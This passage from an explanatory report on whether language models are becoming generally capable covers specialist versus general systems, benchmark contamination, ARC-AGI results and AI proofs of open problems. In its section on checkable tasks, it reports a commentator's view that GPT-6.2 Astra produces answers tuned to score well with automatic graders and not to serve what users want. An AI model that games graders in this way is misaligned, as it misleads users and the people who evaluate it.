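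### What the alternatives have produced

Investors have put a lot of money into the alternatives, which have so far produced more research than products. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun left Meta in November 2025 after 12 years, and Brown University (2026) reported that his company, AMI Labs, had raised over $1 billion. World Labs, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li's company, also works on world models, and its Real-Time Frame Model generates interactive video. LeCun says in his lecture that world models should not be video generators, so critics who agree that a world model is missing disagree about what one is.

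| Company | Approach | Position in 2026 | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Planning with JEPA world models | Over $1 billion raised; no plans for revenue | Generative models trained on the same video plan just as well in new places |
| Ineffable Intelligence (Silver) | Reinforcement learning without human data | Over $1 billion raised in April; no product | Its agents master simulations but need human text for anything broader |
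| World Labs | Generated interactive worlds | $1 billion raised; a real-time video model | The worlds look better, but agents trained in them gain no skill outside |
| Unreasonable Labs | Language model plus symbolic reasoning | $13.5 million raised; a platform for scientific hypotheses | Ordinary language models keep matching its ideas |

None of these companies has a system with anything like the breadth of a language model. The head of Odyssey, another world-model company, told Transformer that current general-purpose world models are roughly equivalent to GPT-2. GPT-3 came only a year after GPT-2, so the comparison implies that world models are still limited but could improve quickly. They will need far more data to make a similar jump, and first-person video of ordinary tasks is much harder to collect than text.

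The scaling view and its critics lead to different expectations on four questions:

1. Can one general model replace the specialist systems that developers build for single tasks?
2. Can it solve problems unlike those it trained on, as Marcus doubts?
3. Can a system that learned mostly from text deal with the physical world, as LeCun denies?
4. Can it carry out long work and keep learning from it, as Silver, Sutton and Hassabis think a general system must?

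## Whether one general model can replace specialist systems

If language models are a route from narrow AI to general capability, one model should match systems built for single tasks, and training in one field should help it in others. General models have caught up with specialist systems in much written work, including medical exam questions and contest mathematics. Specialist systems still lead in chess, protein structure prediction and hurricane forecasting. The evidence that skills carry over between fields is weaker.

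### Finance and medicine in 2023

In March 2023 the financial-data company Bloomberg introduced a language model with 50 billion weights, trained on general text and on financial documents that its analysts had collected over forty years. *BloombergGPT* (2023) argued that general models could not replace ones made for a particular field. Within months, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with BloombergGPT and with small models that other researchers had trained for one task each.

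| Task | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | Small single-task model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the mood of financial news and posts | 88.1 | 75.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 86.0 | 82.2 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 56.7 | 60.8 | 82.7 |
| Answering a series of questions about company accounts | 76.5 | 43.4 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on three of these four tasks without special training in finance. But GPT-4 was probably much larger, and Li and colleagues suggest that its size may explain the result, so the comparison does not show that specialising is useless. GPT-4 also did worse than the small models on the headline and name tasks.

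The small model that was best at finding names used an older statistical method for labelling words in sequence. It scored 82.7 when trained on agreements like those in the test, but only 17.2 when trained on general text. All of GPT-4's scores fell between these two.

There was a similar result in medicine later that year. Google's Med-PaLM 2, which was trained on medical material, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five fixed examples in its prompt. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing the model's weights.

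The Medprompt method first has GPT-4 write out its reasoning for each question in a training set, and discards any reasoning that ends in a wrong answer. For each test question, the software finds the five most similar training questions and puts them in the prompt with their reasoning. GPT-4 then answers five times, with the answer choices in a different order each time, and the most common answer is used. In a separate test, GPT-4 scored 86.9% when the reasoning in the prompt was written by GPT-4 and 83.8% when it was written by clinicians.

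Medprompt relied on many medical questions with known answers, so the complete system had some specialist help. But its method isn't specific to medicine, and it helped about as much in fields such as law, accounting and electrical engineering. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) found that OpenAI's o1-preview did even better with a plain prompt, and that adding worked examples made its performance worse. Nori and colleagues warn that multiple-choice exams leave out much of what doctors do, so these results don't show that a general model can replace a medical system in a clinic.

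### Programming contests

OpenAI compared hand-designed strategies with general training. For the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, it built o1-ioi by giving o1 extra reinforcement learning on programming and adding one such strategy. The system split each problem into its scored parts and wrote 10,000 programs for each part. It then grouped programs that gave the same outputs on random inputs, ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. According to *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600 points, about the middle of the human field. With 50 randomly chosen submissions, it would have scored 156.

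OpenAI later gave the same problems to o3, a general reasoning model, without the elaborate strategy. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation to generate. These scored 396 points, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360. During training, o3 had learned to write a slow, simple program to check the answers of its fast one, which replaced part of the hand-made strategy. However, o3 also had more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi, so the strategy was not the only difference between the two systems.

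Hand-made strategies soon returned. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, used one to get a gold-level score at IOI 2025 from gpt-oss-120b, a general model whose weights anyone can download. The same Nvidia group then ran a better-controlled test of specialisation by measuring the same models before and after contest training. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, report these scores on IOI 2025, with one program per problem part counted:

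| Model | Before contest training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano (3 billion weights active per token) | 21.7% | 48.5% |
| Nemotron Ultra (55 billion active) | 45.5% | 50.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wrote the training solutions | 55.3% | |
| GLM 5.2, a general model | 66.0% | |

Specialising helped the weaker model, Nano, a lot and the stronger one, Ultra, only a little, although Ultra also had less of the training. Neither caught up with GLM 5.2, the general model that wrote their training examples, so a developer who wants the highest score on one attempt would do better to pick GLM 5.2. But the specialised Nano narrowly beat the unspecialised Ultra while using about one-eighteenth as many weights per token, so specialising can still save a lot of money.

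The contest-trained system did very well when it was allowed many attempts. In each of five rounds, Ficek and colleagues had Ultra write up to 200 programs, submit ten that differed from each other, and use the scores to try again. This raised its IOI 2025 score from 304 to 502 points, whereas contest training had added about 31. At IOI 2026, a version adapted to the contest scored 535, and the best human scored 498. Much of the specialisation was in the procedure around the model, so a stronger general model using the same procedure might have done as well.

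### The Mathematical Olympiad

In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialist systems on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Together the systems scored 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

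A year later, language models from DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35, writing their proofs in ordinary mathematical English within the contest's time limit. DeepMind's model was partly specialised, because the company had given it a collection of good solutions and some hints about olympiad problems. The models tested in the benchmark *MathArena* (2025) scored below 40%, but Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* notes that the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved one of the moderately hard problems when it had four tries. The gold-level results built on an ability that commercial models already partly had.

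By 2026 both general and specialist systems could get full marks at the maths Olympiad, so the contest was too easy to show which kind was better. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that a language model from the Chinese social-media company RedNote scored the full 42 points. According to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, an investor gave the same problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and Axiom Math, and all four scored 42. Axiom Math specialises in mathematics, while the other three companies make general models. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. General models have since proved open conjectures, so mathematics is now the clearest case of a general model overtaking a specialist.

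### Where specialists still lead

A chess engine such as Stockfish examines millions of positions a second on an ordinary computer. A language model that reasons in words can consider only a tiny fraction of that number in the time allowed for a move. In August 2025 OpenAI's o3 won a chess tournament for general models, and the former world champion Magnus Carlsen guessed that its rating was about 1200, the level of a casual club player. Top engines are rated above 3500. Newer models may play much better, but they still examine positions far more slowly than engines do.

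The transformer design isn't what holds language models back at chess. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 270 million weights on positions from 10 million games, using scores from the chess engine Stockfish. Without searching ahead, it reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people. But it needed a specialist engine to score its training positions, and it could only play chess.

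In biology, AlphaFold 2 learned to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence using about 170,000 structures measured in laboratories. Written descriptions of proteins contain little of that information, which is an obstacle to replacing AlphaFold 2 with a general language model. The method behind language models does work on proteins, though. Lin, Akin and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*, trained a transformer to fill in missing amino acids and used what it had learned to predict structures. Their system was faster than AlphaFold 2 but less accurate overall. As with AlphaZero, the learning procedure was more general than any one system it produced.

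DeepMind's hurricane model likewise learned from reconstructions of past weather and records of past storms. The meteorologist Michael Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, found that through 6 September it had predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by up to 30% at five days ahead. A language model can explain the forecast or read the center's bulletin, but to make a forecast it would need weather measurements and a way to calculate how the atmosphere will change.

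A specialist system can also be preferable because it needs less computing. The best headline classifier in the finance tests was a version of BERT, an early transformer that has about 110 million weights in its standard size. The computing needed to read a token is roughly proportional to the number of weights, so BloombergGPT needs about 450 times as much. It still scored 13 points lower. A bank that sorts millions of headlines a day might therefore choose the specialist even if a general model were slightly more accurate.

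### The general factor in model scores

A model could match many specialists because it has one broad ability, or because its developers trained it separately on each task. Psychologists face a similar question about people. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. To explain this, he proposed a common factor, *g*, or general intelligence.

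Researchers can measure how strongly scores go together with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between people. If $K$ tests all have the same correlation $r$ with each other, that sum captures this share of the variation:

$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}$$

If five tests are unrelated, the first principal component explains 20% of the variance in scores. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.4, it explains 52%, within the 40–60% typical of human tests.

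In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for a general factor in data on 39 language models and 14 benchmarks from 2019 to 2025. Nineteen models had scores on all five main tests, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A single factor explained 90% of the variation in these scores, far more than in people. Some of this is because newer models are better at everything. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%, but all the correlations between tests stayed positive, so a model that was unusually good for its date at one test was usually good at the others too.

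The "fall" in the title comes from comparing models released close together. The factor captured 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among those from April to September 2024. Krakauer attributes this to growing specialisation. But each group has only seven models with complete scores, and correlations can also drop because the best models all score near full marks on the easier tests. Krakauer also looked for a second factor, but found none clearly stronger than shuffled data would produce.

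Krakauer also claims that models trade one skill against another. After he subtracts the general factor, seven of the ten correlations turn negative, and the average across all ten is −0.24. The subtraction mostly explains this. When five tests contribute almost equally to the factor, what remains of each model's five scores must sum to nearly zero, so the average correlation must be around −1/4 if the remainders vary by similar amounts. The pattern may be informative, since competition mathematics still correlates with science, and arithmetic with programming, but it does not show that improving at one skill makes a model worse at another.

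The general factor is a real statistical pattern, but it is weak evidence of transfer. A company that trains each new model on more mathematics, code and science will raise all the scores together, even if none of that training helps outside its own field. The size of the factor also depends on which tests are used. Dhar and colleagues found that models' scores on the ARC puzzles poorly predicted which models people preferred in LMArena, where users vote between two answers. Krakauer's five tests leave out chess, protein structure and weather.

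### Whether training in one field helps in others

Researchers can test transfer by training a model in one field and testing it in another. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compared more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most that had become good at mathematics had improved little in other fields. The team then trained copies of the model Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved in other fields, while copies trained to imitate worked solutions often lost general abilities. Transfer therefore seems to depend on the training method as well as the subject.

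Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) got a less uniform result in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*. They collected 92,000 checkable problems in six fields. Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the reinforcement learning was in a different field. Performance on logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables improved substantially only when the model was trained on them directly. Cheng and colleagues connect this to pretraining, which had included much more material from the first three fields. That fits the view that reinforcement learning often draws out abilities a model already gained in pretraining.

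In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), Hu, Zhu and colleagues also found large gains on tasks similar to the training problems, but these gains could vanish on tasks that required a different pattern of reasoning. Together, the experiments suggest that training on one kind of problem does improve performance on others, but mainly on similar ones. The experiments used fairly small open models, and larger models may show more transfer. The leading companies' results can't settle this, because those companies train on many fields at once and outsiders can't tell which training produced which improvement.

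If transfer stays local, developers can broaden a model by training it on more fields. But they will have to keep finding new problems and ways to grade the answers, much as the makers of expert systems had to keep interviewing specialists. Strong transfer would let a model become competent in fields for which nobody had prepared training problems, which is closer to what most people mean by general capability.

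### A general model that calls specialist tools

A language model that plays chess poorly can still win a game if it can run Stockfish, a chess engine. Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Toolformer* how a model can learn when to use external tools. Their model inserted possible calls to a calculator, a search engine and other tools into ordinary text. The researchers kept the calls whose results made the following words easier to predict, and trained the model on them. The trained model had 6.7 billion weights and beat GPT-3, which is 26 times as large, at arithmetic word problems.

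In *ChemCrow*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) connected GPT-4 to 18 chemistry tools. The system planned the synthesis of an insect repellent and carried it out on a robotic platform. Expert chemists preferred its answers to those of GPT-4 alone, but when the researchers used GPT-4 as the judge, it could not distinguish the tool-assisted answers from plainly wrong ones. Current models are far more capable, but the result shows why a model with tools still needs knowledge to choose the right tool, give it sensible inputs and recognize when the output is wrong.

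Krakauer argues that testing models without tools is like forbidding a literate person to write anything down. This is a good reason to judge a model together with its tools, which performance-based definitions, such as the one in OpenAI's charter, already allow. Under Chollet's definition, however, a chess engine counts as built-in knowledge, so using one is little evidence of how efficiently the system learns. The dispute is partly about whether "general" should describe the network alone or the network with its tools.

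Tools strengthen the practical case for language models because one network no longer has to contain every skill. Specialist systems that a model can call add to it more than they compete with it, but its abilities then depend on which of those systems exist. When a capable model lacks a tool, it can write software and train a small network, but it can't always get the data. In 1990, biologists had measured only a few hundred protein structures, so even an excellent general model would have had no AlphaFold to call and far too little data to build one.

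## Whether the models can solve unfamiliar problems

A language model can score well on a test because it can solve that kind of problem, or because it trained on very similar problems. Only the first would help it with new work. Marcus and other critics suspect that familiarity explains most high scores. Results from 2026 make that hard to believe of the strongest models, which have learned the rules of games they had never seen and proved theorems that nobody had proved before. The same models still make mistakes on easy questions, and their scores can depend heavily on how a tester runs them.

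### Leaked questions

Benchmark contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data. This can happen by accident, because most tests are on the public web, where developers collect training text. One way to detect it is to hide a wrong option in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it. Knowing the subject wouldn't tell the model how the examiner worded a wrong option. Deng, Zhao and colleagues tried this in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2023), and GPT-4 reproduced the hidden option word for word 57% of the time on MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions.

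Outsiders can rarely rule out contamination. Landgrebe and Smith cite a review of 55 studies, which found no detection method that was reliable for every type of contamination and every kind of access to a model. So testers have tried to design tests where memorising would help little.

| Design | What it guards against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the questions secret | Memorised answers | Developers can train on similar questions |
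| Change the names, numbers or wording of known questions | Memorised answers and habits tied to the wording | The new version may simply be harder |
| Give every problem its own rule | Memorised methods | Developers can train on the same format |

SWE-bench Pro is a programming test that uses companies' private code to keep its questions secret. Leading models scored about 23% when it came out, while similar models scored over 70% on SWE-bench Verified, which uses public code. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that SWE-bench Pro's tasks were also longer and harder, so contamination explains only an unknown part of the gap.

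Keeping questions secret also doesn't stop developers from trying to raise their models' scores on a particular test. Landgrebe and Smith connect this to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people target it. Sarma and colleagues report that, within two years, models often saturate leading benchmarks, meaning they score too high for the test to distinguish between them. They recommend replacing questions every month or using software to generate new ones when the test is run.

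### Altered problems

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school arithmetic problems into templates and made 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models scored somewhat lower on the new versions than on the originals, and changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. GPT-4o, one of the strongest models in the study, scored about 95% on both the originals and the new versions.

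The team also added remarks that did not affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit small. The answer is still 190, but some models subtracted the five and gave 185. Remarks like this lowered scores by up to 65 points, and by about 17 points for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model.

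Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov replied in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) that chance could explain much of the variation between versions. If a model has probability $p$ of solving each of $n$ problems, its score has a standard deviation of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p=0.8$ and $n=100$, the standard deviation is 4 points, so scores from 72% to 88% would be unremarkable. They also noted that the new numbers tended to be larger, which makes the arithmetic harder.

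Chance can't explain a drop of 65 points. But school problems rarely include irrelevant facts, so people might well have been misled by the detail about the kiwis too. The Apple team didn't test this. When French researchers told children in 1979 how many sheep and goats were on a ship and asked for the captain's age, most of the children calculated a number.

Marcus cites the Apple group's next study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), on the Tower of Hanoi. It tested models on four puzzles that get harder as pieces are added but keep the same rules. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones at medium sizes, but every model failed completely beyond some size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. Even giving the models the solution method didn't help.

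The best evidence that the models were memorising came from comparing two of the puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up to about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong after about four in a river-crossing puzzle, which is much rarer on the web.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) found faults in the design of the puzzle tests in *The Illusion of Thinking*. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models were bound to fail them. The models also had to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi, but did well when allowed to write a program that printed the moves instead. Lawsen later said that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes. It argued that the models ran out of space, but the ten-disc solution takes roughly 10,000 tokens and the models had 64,000.

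Occasional errors, though a real weakness, explain part of the collapse better than a failure to understand the puzzle does. A model that generally applies the right rule but gets 0.5% of moves wrong will complete all 1,023 moves of the ten-disc puzzle less than 1% of the time.

Both studies are out of date as descriptions of the leading models, but researchers still use their method. *Humanity's First Exam*, a November 2026 test discussed below, also checks whether a model can answer close variants of the same question.

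### The ARC puzzles

Chollet published the ARC puzzles in 2019 to test how efficiently a system picks up a new skill. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, with an input and an output in each pair. In one puzzle, the inputs contain grey vertical bars of different heights. In the outputs, the tallest bar is blue, the next tallest red, then green, then yellow. The solver has to work out that height determines colour, apply this to a new grid, and get every cell right. Another puzzle might involve completing a symmetrical pattern or moving a shape until it hits a wall. Vakde points out in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every puzzle has a different rule, although some concepts recur.

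The organisation ARC Prize has run competitions on the puzzles since 2024. ARC Prize (2024) reported that the best score in the first competition rose from 33% to 55.5%. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computing power.

In March 2025 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2, which had the same format as its predecessor but harder rules, and o3 scored 3%. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted this as part of a strong case against AGI arriving very soon. That evidence soon weakened as scores rose. The winner of that year's competition scored 24%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and competitors were limited to far less computing power than the big companies use. By Christmas the start-up Poetiq had reached 75% on the public puzzles by adding its own prompts and code to GPT-5.2,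 The Decoder reported in *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%.

Small models trained only on such puzzles can also solve some of them. Vakde trained a transformer from scratch in an hour and a half for 67 cents, and it solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles. It scored only 7% on ARC-AGI-2, but another model trained from scratch, with 76 million weights, later scored 35.69%. A high ARC score is therefore not enough to show general capability. It is much stronger evidence when the model can also write software and prove theorems, because the same network does all three.

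### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid pairs with simple video games. A player sees a coloured grid and has a few possible actions, but gets no instructions. The player has to work out the rules by trying things, guess what counts as winning and plan how to do it. Later levels build on earlier ones. In one game, for example, the player finds a way through a maze while dealing with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize keeps some games hidden so nobody can memorise them.

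The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions a player takes to complete a level, compared with a human reference. The ratio of the human's actions to the player's is squared, so a model that takes twice as many actions as the human gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A very low score can therefore mean that a model finished levels but used many more actions than the human. Early models, however, mostly failed to finish levels. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that by July, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one game.

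Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose faster than on either of the earlier tests. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored below 1% in the spring. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called scandalous for a model so good at other things. Two months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on its standard set-up and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models. Faisal (2026) gives the most recent results in *ARC Prize 2026*.

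| Model | Date | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 | Spring 2026 | under 1% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | by December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by December 2026 | 81.2% | |

In September, Chollet recalled predicting at the launch that a leading model would saturate the test in about a year, depending on how much developers explicitly targeted it. It took about six months, and he expected the speed of progress to surprise a lot of people.

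GPT-6 Astra also learned the games efficiently. Before the launch, ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. On the adapted set-up, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after models could finish the games. This is the most impressive result so far under Chollet's idea of intelligence, because the number of actions measures how much experience of a game the player needed. However, it doesn't count what the model learned in training. The run also cost about $17,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they tried.

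In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game, recording where objects were, which controls moved them and what it planned to do next. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", because he has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. Supporters of language models can answer that nobody built the symbols in, and that the model made them up because they were useful. Marcus thinks the key question is how robust this skill is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

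### Why one model has two scores

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with an adapted one, using the same weights. The difference comes from what the model retained between moves. In the standard set-up, it can carry notes from one move to the next, but any reasoning it doesn't write down is lost. The adapted set-up preserves the hidden reasoning between moves and compresses the history when it gets too long.

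OpenAI can fairly argue that the standard set-up handicaps its models. Its products normally preserve the model's reasoning, and a person playing the games doesn't forget every unwritten thought after each move. The adapted set-up also doesn't give the model the rules of a game. ARC Prize's results for the earlier GPT-6 Astra support OpenAI's argument. Astra scored at least 96.7% on the adapted set-up however much reasoning it was allowed, but between 17.5% and 62.7% on the standard one. Keeping its reasoning would not have helped this much if the model had been unable to work out the rules.

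Sceptics attribute the 100% to the model and its software together. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes this complaint about the 99.9% score. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, by a company promoting its own harness, reports an even bigger gap for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%. ARC Prize says that the standard set-up provides all the information a player needs, and that a future AGI should be able to win with it. Deciding what to write down for later is also a useful skill.

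Both scores come from unfamiliar games, so both are evidence that the model can generalise. Memory explains most of the gap between them, which matters more for judging the network by itself than for judging what the product can do.

A better reason for caution is that the format of the games stopped being new in March 2026. Developers could practise on the public games and make more like them. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes how much preparation can go into a high score. Frieder's agent tests each guess about the rules by trying a few actions at a time, and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard without training on the test games, but one of the two final entries used weights trained by reinforcement learning on the agent's earlier runs.

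The history of the series also supports this caution. Each time ARC Prize changed the test, scores fell, from 87.5% to 3% in 2025 and from well over half to under 1% in 2026, so skill at one format did not carry straight over to the next. But models took about five years to do well on the first version, nine months on the second and less than six months on the third. This speedup suggests that they are doing more than getting used to each format, though it could also be because companies are trying much harder.

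ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of AGI, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. According to Faisal, that test will require new ideas, not just the use of known ones.

### Open problems as a test of novelty

Open problems are an even better test than secret questions, because nobody knows the answers. Three results from autumn 2026 are especially strong evidence that language models can do more than repeat their training data.

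On 6 October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which is about approximate solutions to hard problems. One such problem is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Finding the best division is impractical for large networks, but a standard method guarantees about 87.8% of the maximum number of links. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is as hard as finding the best division. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

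The second result is about multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. The schoolbook method takes about $n^3$ steps for two $n$-by-$n$ matrices. Decades of work had cut this to about $n^{2.37}$, and many researchers expected the limit to be $n^2$. Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that OpenAI's model proved the limit is $n^{9/4}$. At that limit, doubling the size of the matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the schoolbook method. The model could not have copied this answer from the literature, since many experts had expected a different one.

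In November, Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann had stated in 1859. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. How much credit the model deserves is less clear than in the other two cases, because it worked with a mathematician.

Contamination can't explain any of these results. Critics can still say that a model's proof combines existing ideas, but most proofs by people do too, and Moshkovitz's comment is evidence against that description in at least one case. The results show that language models can produce important ideas that nobody had before. How often they do so is unknown, because companies announce the problems their models solve and seldom list the failed attempts.

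The number of failures hardly matters in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof. Suppose a model has one chance in a thousand of proving a theorem on each attempt. Its chance of at least one success in 5,000 attempts is

$$1-0.999^{5000}\approx 99.3\%$$

If a model proves a theorem correctly once in 1,000 attempts, about five of 5,000 attempts will be correct, and a proof checker such as Lean will find them. If the task is instead to work out why a company is losing customers, the model can write 5,000 explanations just as easily, but no program can pick out the five good ones, and an explanation chosen at random will still be wrong 999 times in 1,000. A model whose single attempts are equally good at both tasks can therefore be superhuman at the one with a checker and nearly useless at the other.

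Training widens the difference, because reinforcement learning also works best where a computer can check the answer. People can grade a diagnosis of a business or a reading of a historical document, but they do it slowly and often disagree.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but is extremely bad at telling what a user wants. It also seems very good at producing answers that an automatic grader would score highly, which aren't always what the user had in mind. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, contrasts the model's 100% score on ARC-AGI-3 with users' complaints. Impressions like these are much weaker evidence than a checked proof, but it would also be hard to prove that a model had become excellent at judging what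 people want.

### Easy questions and uneven performance

A language model that can do advanced mathematics may still fail at simple tasks, which is rarely true of people. By July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks, but it scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people can learn in minutes. Much of that gap came from the set-up, since OpenAI tripled the score by changing two settings.

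*Humanity's First Exam*, published in November 2026 by Kelly and colleagues at Google, looks for weaknesses more systematically. The team started from questions that some model had already got wrong and built 544 that are easy for people. Of the 18 models they tested, the five best answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try.

The team then counted a question as solved only if the model was right every time, across repeated tries and close variants. By this standard the top five averaged 86%. A model that always failed the same 3% of questions would have stayed at 97%, so the drop means that many mistakes occur on only some tries or variants of a question. For example, a model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each try would get five in a row right 86% of the time. The best models usually have the ability to answer but sometimes fail to, whereas Marcus's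 small networks of the 1990s got every odd number wrong because they had never learned the rule.

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst. For an open problem, only the best performance matters, because one correct proof in a thousand attempts is enough. But someone who lets a model answer customers or handle invoices without supervision needs to know how badly it can do. If 14% of easy questions sometimes get a wrong answer, that person will need a way to catch the mistakes. The figure probably overstates the risk in ordinary work, though, because the team chose the kind of questions that models were already known to get wrong.

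Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with these than with text. A model can recheck a calculation, but if it has misread a picture, more reasoning will start from the same misreading.

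## Whether the models can deal with the physical world

The leading models still misread simple pictures, which raises a larger doubt about whether a system that learned mostly from text can deal with the physical world. LeCun thinks it can't, because text leaves out most of what people learn by watching and moving. To investigate, some researchers have looked inside networks that predict sequences to see whether they form a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen next. Others have connected language models to robots and counted how often the robots succeed.

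### Reading a board from a network

In Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The legal moves depend on the discs' colours, which a list of the squares played doesn't show. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on such lists from 20 million random games without giving it the rules. Its top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because a network trained without any games that began with a particular first move had an error rate of just 0.02% on games it could not have seen.

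The team looked for a representation of the board inside the network using a probe, which is a second, much smaller network. The probe receives the numbers active inside Othello-GPT after a run of moves and learns to guess whether each square is empty, black or white. It can learn to guess well only if those numbers contain information about the board. The best probe got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% when the team used the same method on an untrained network.

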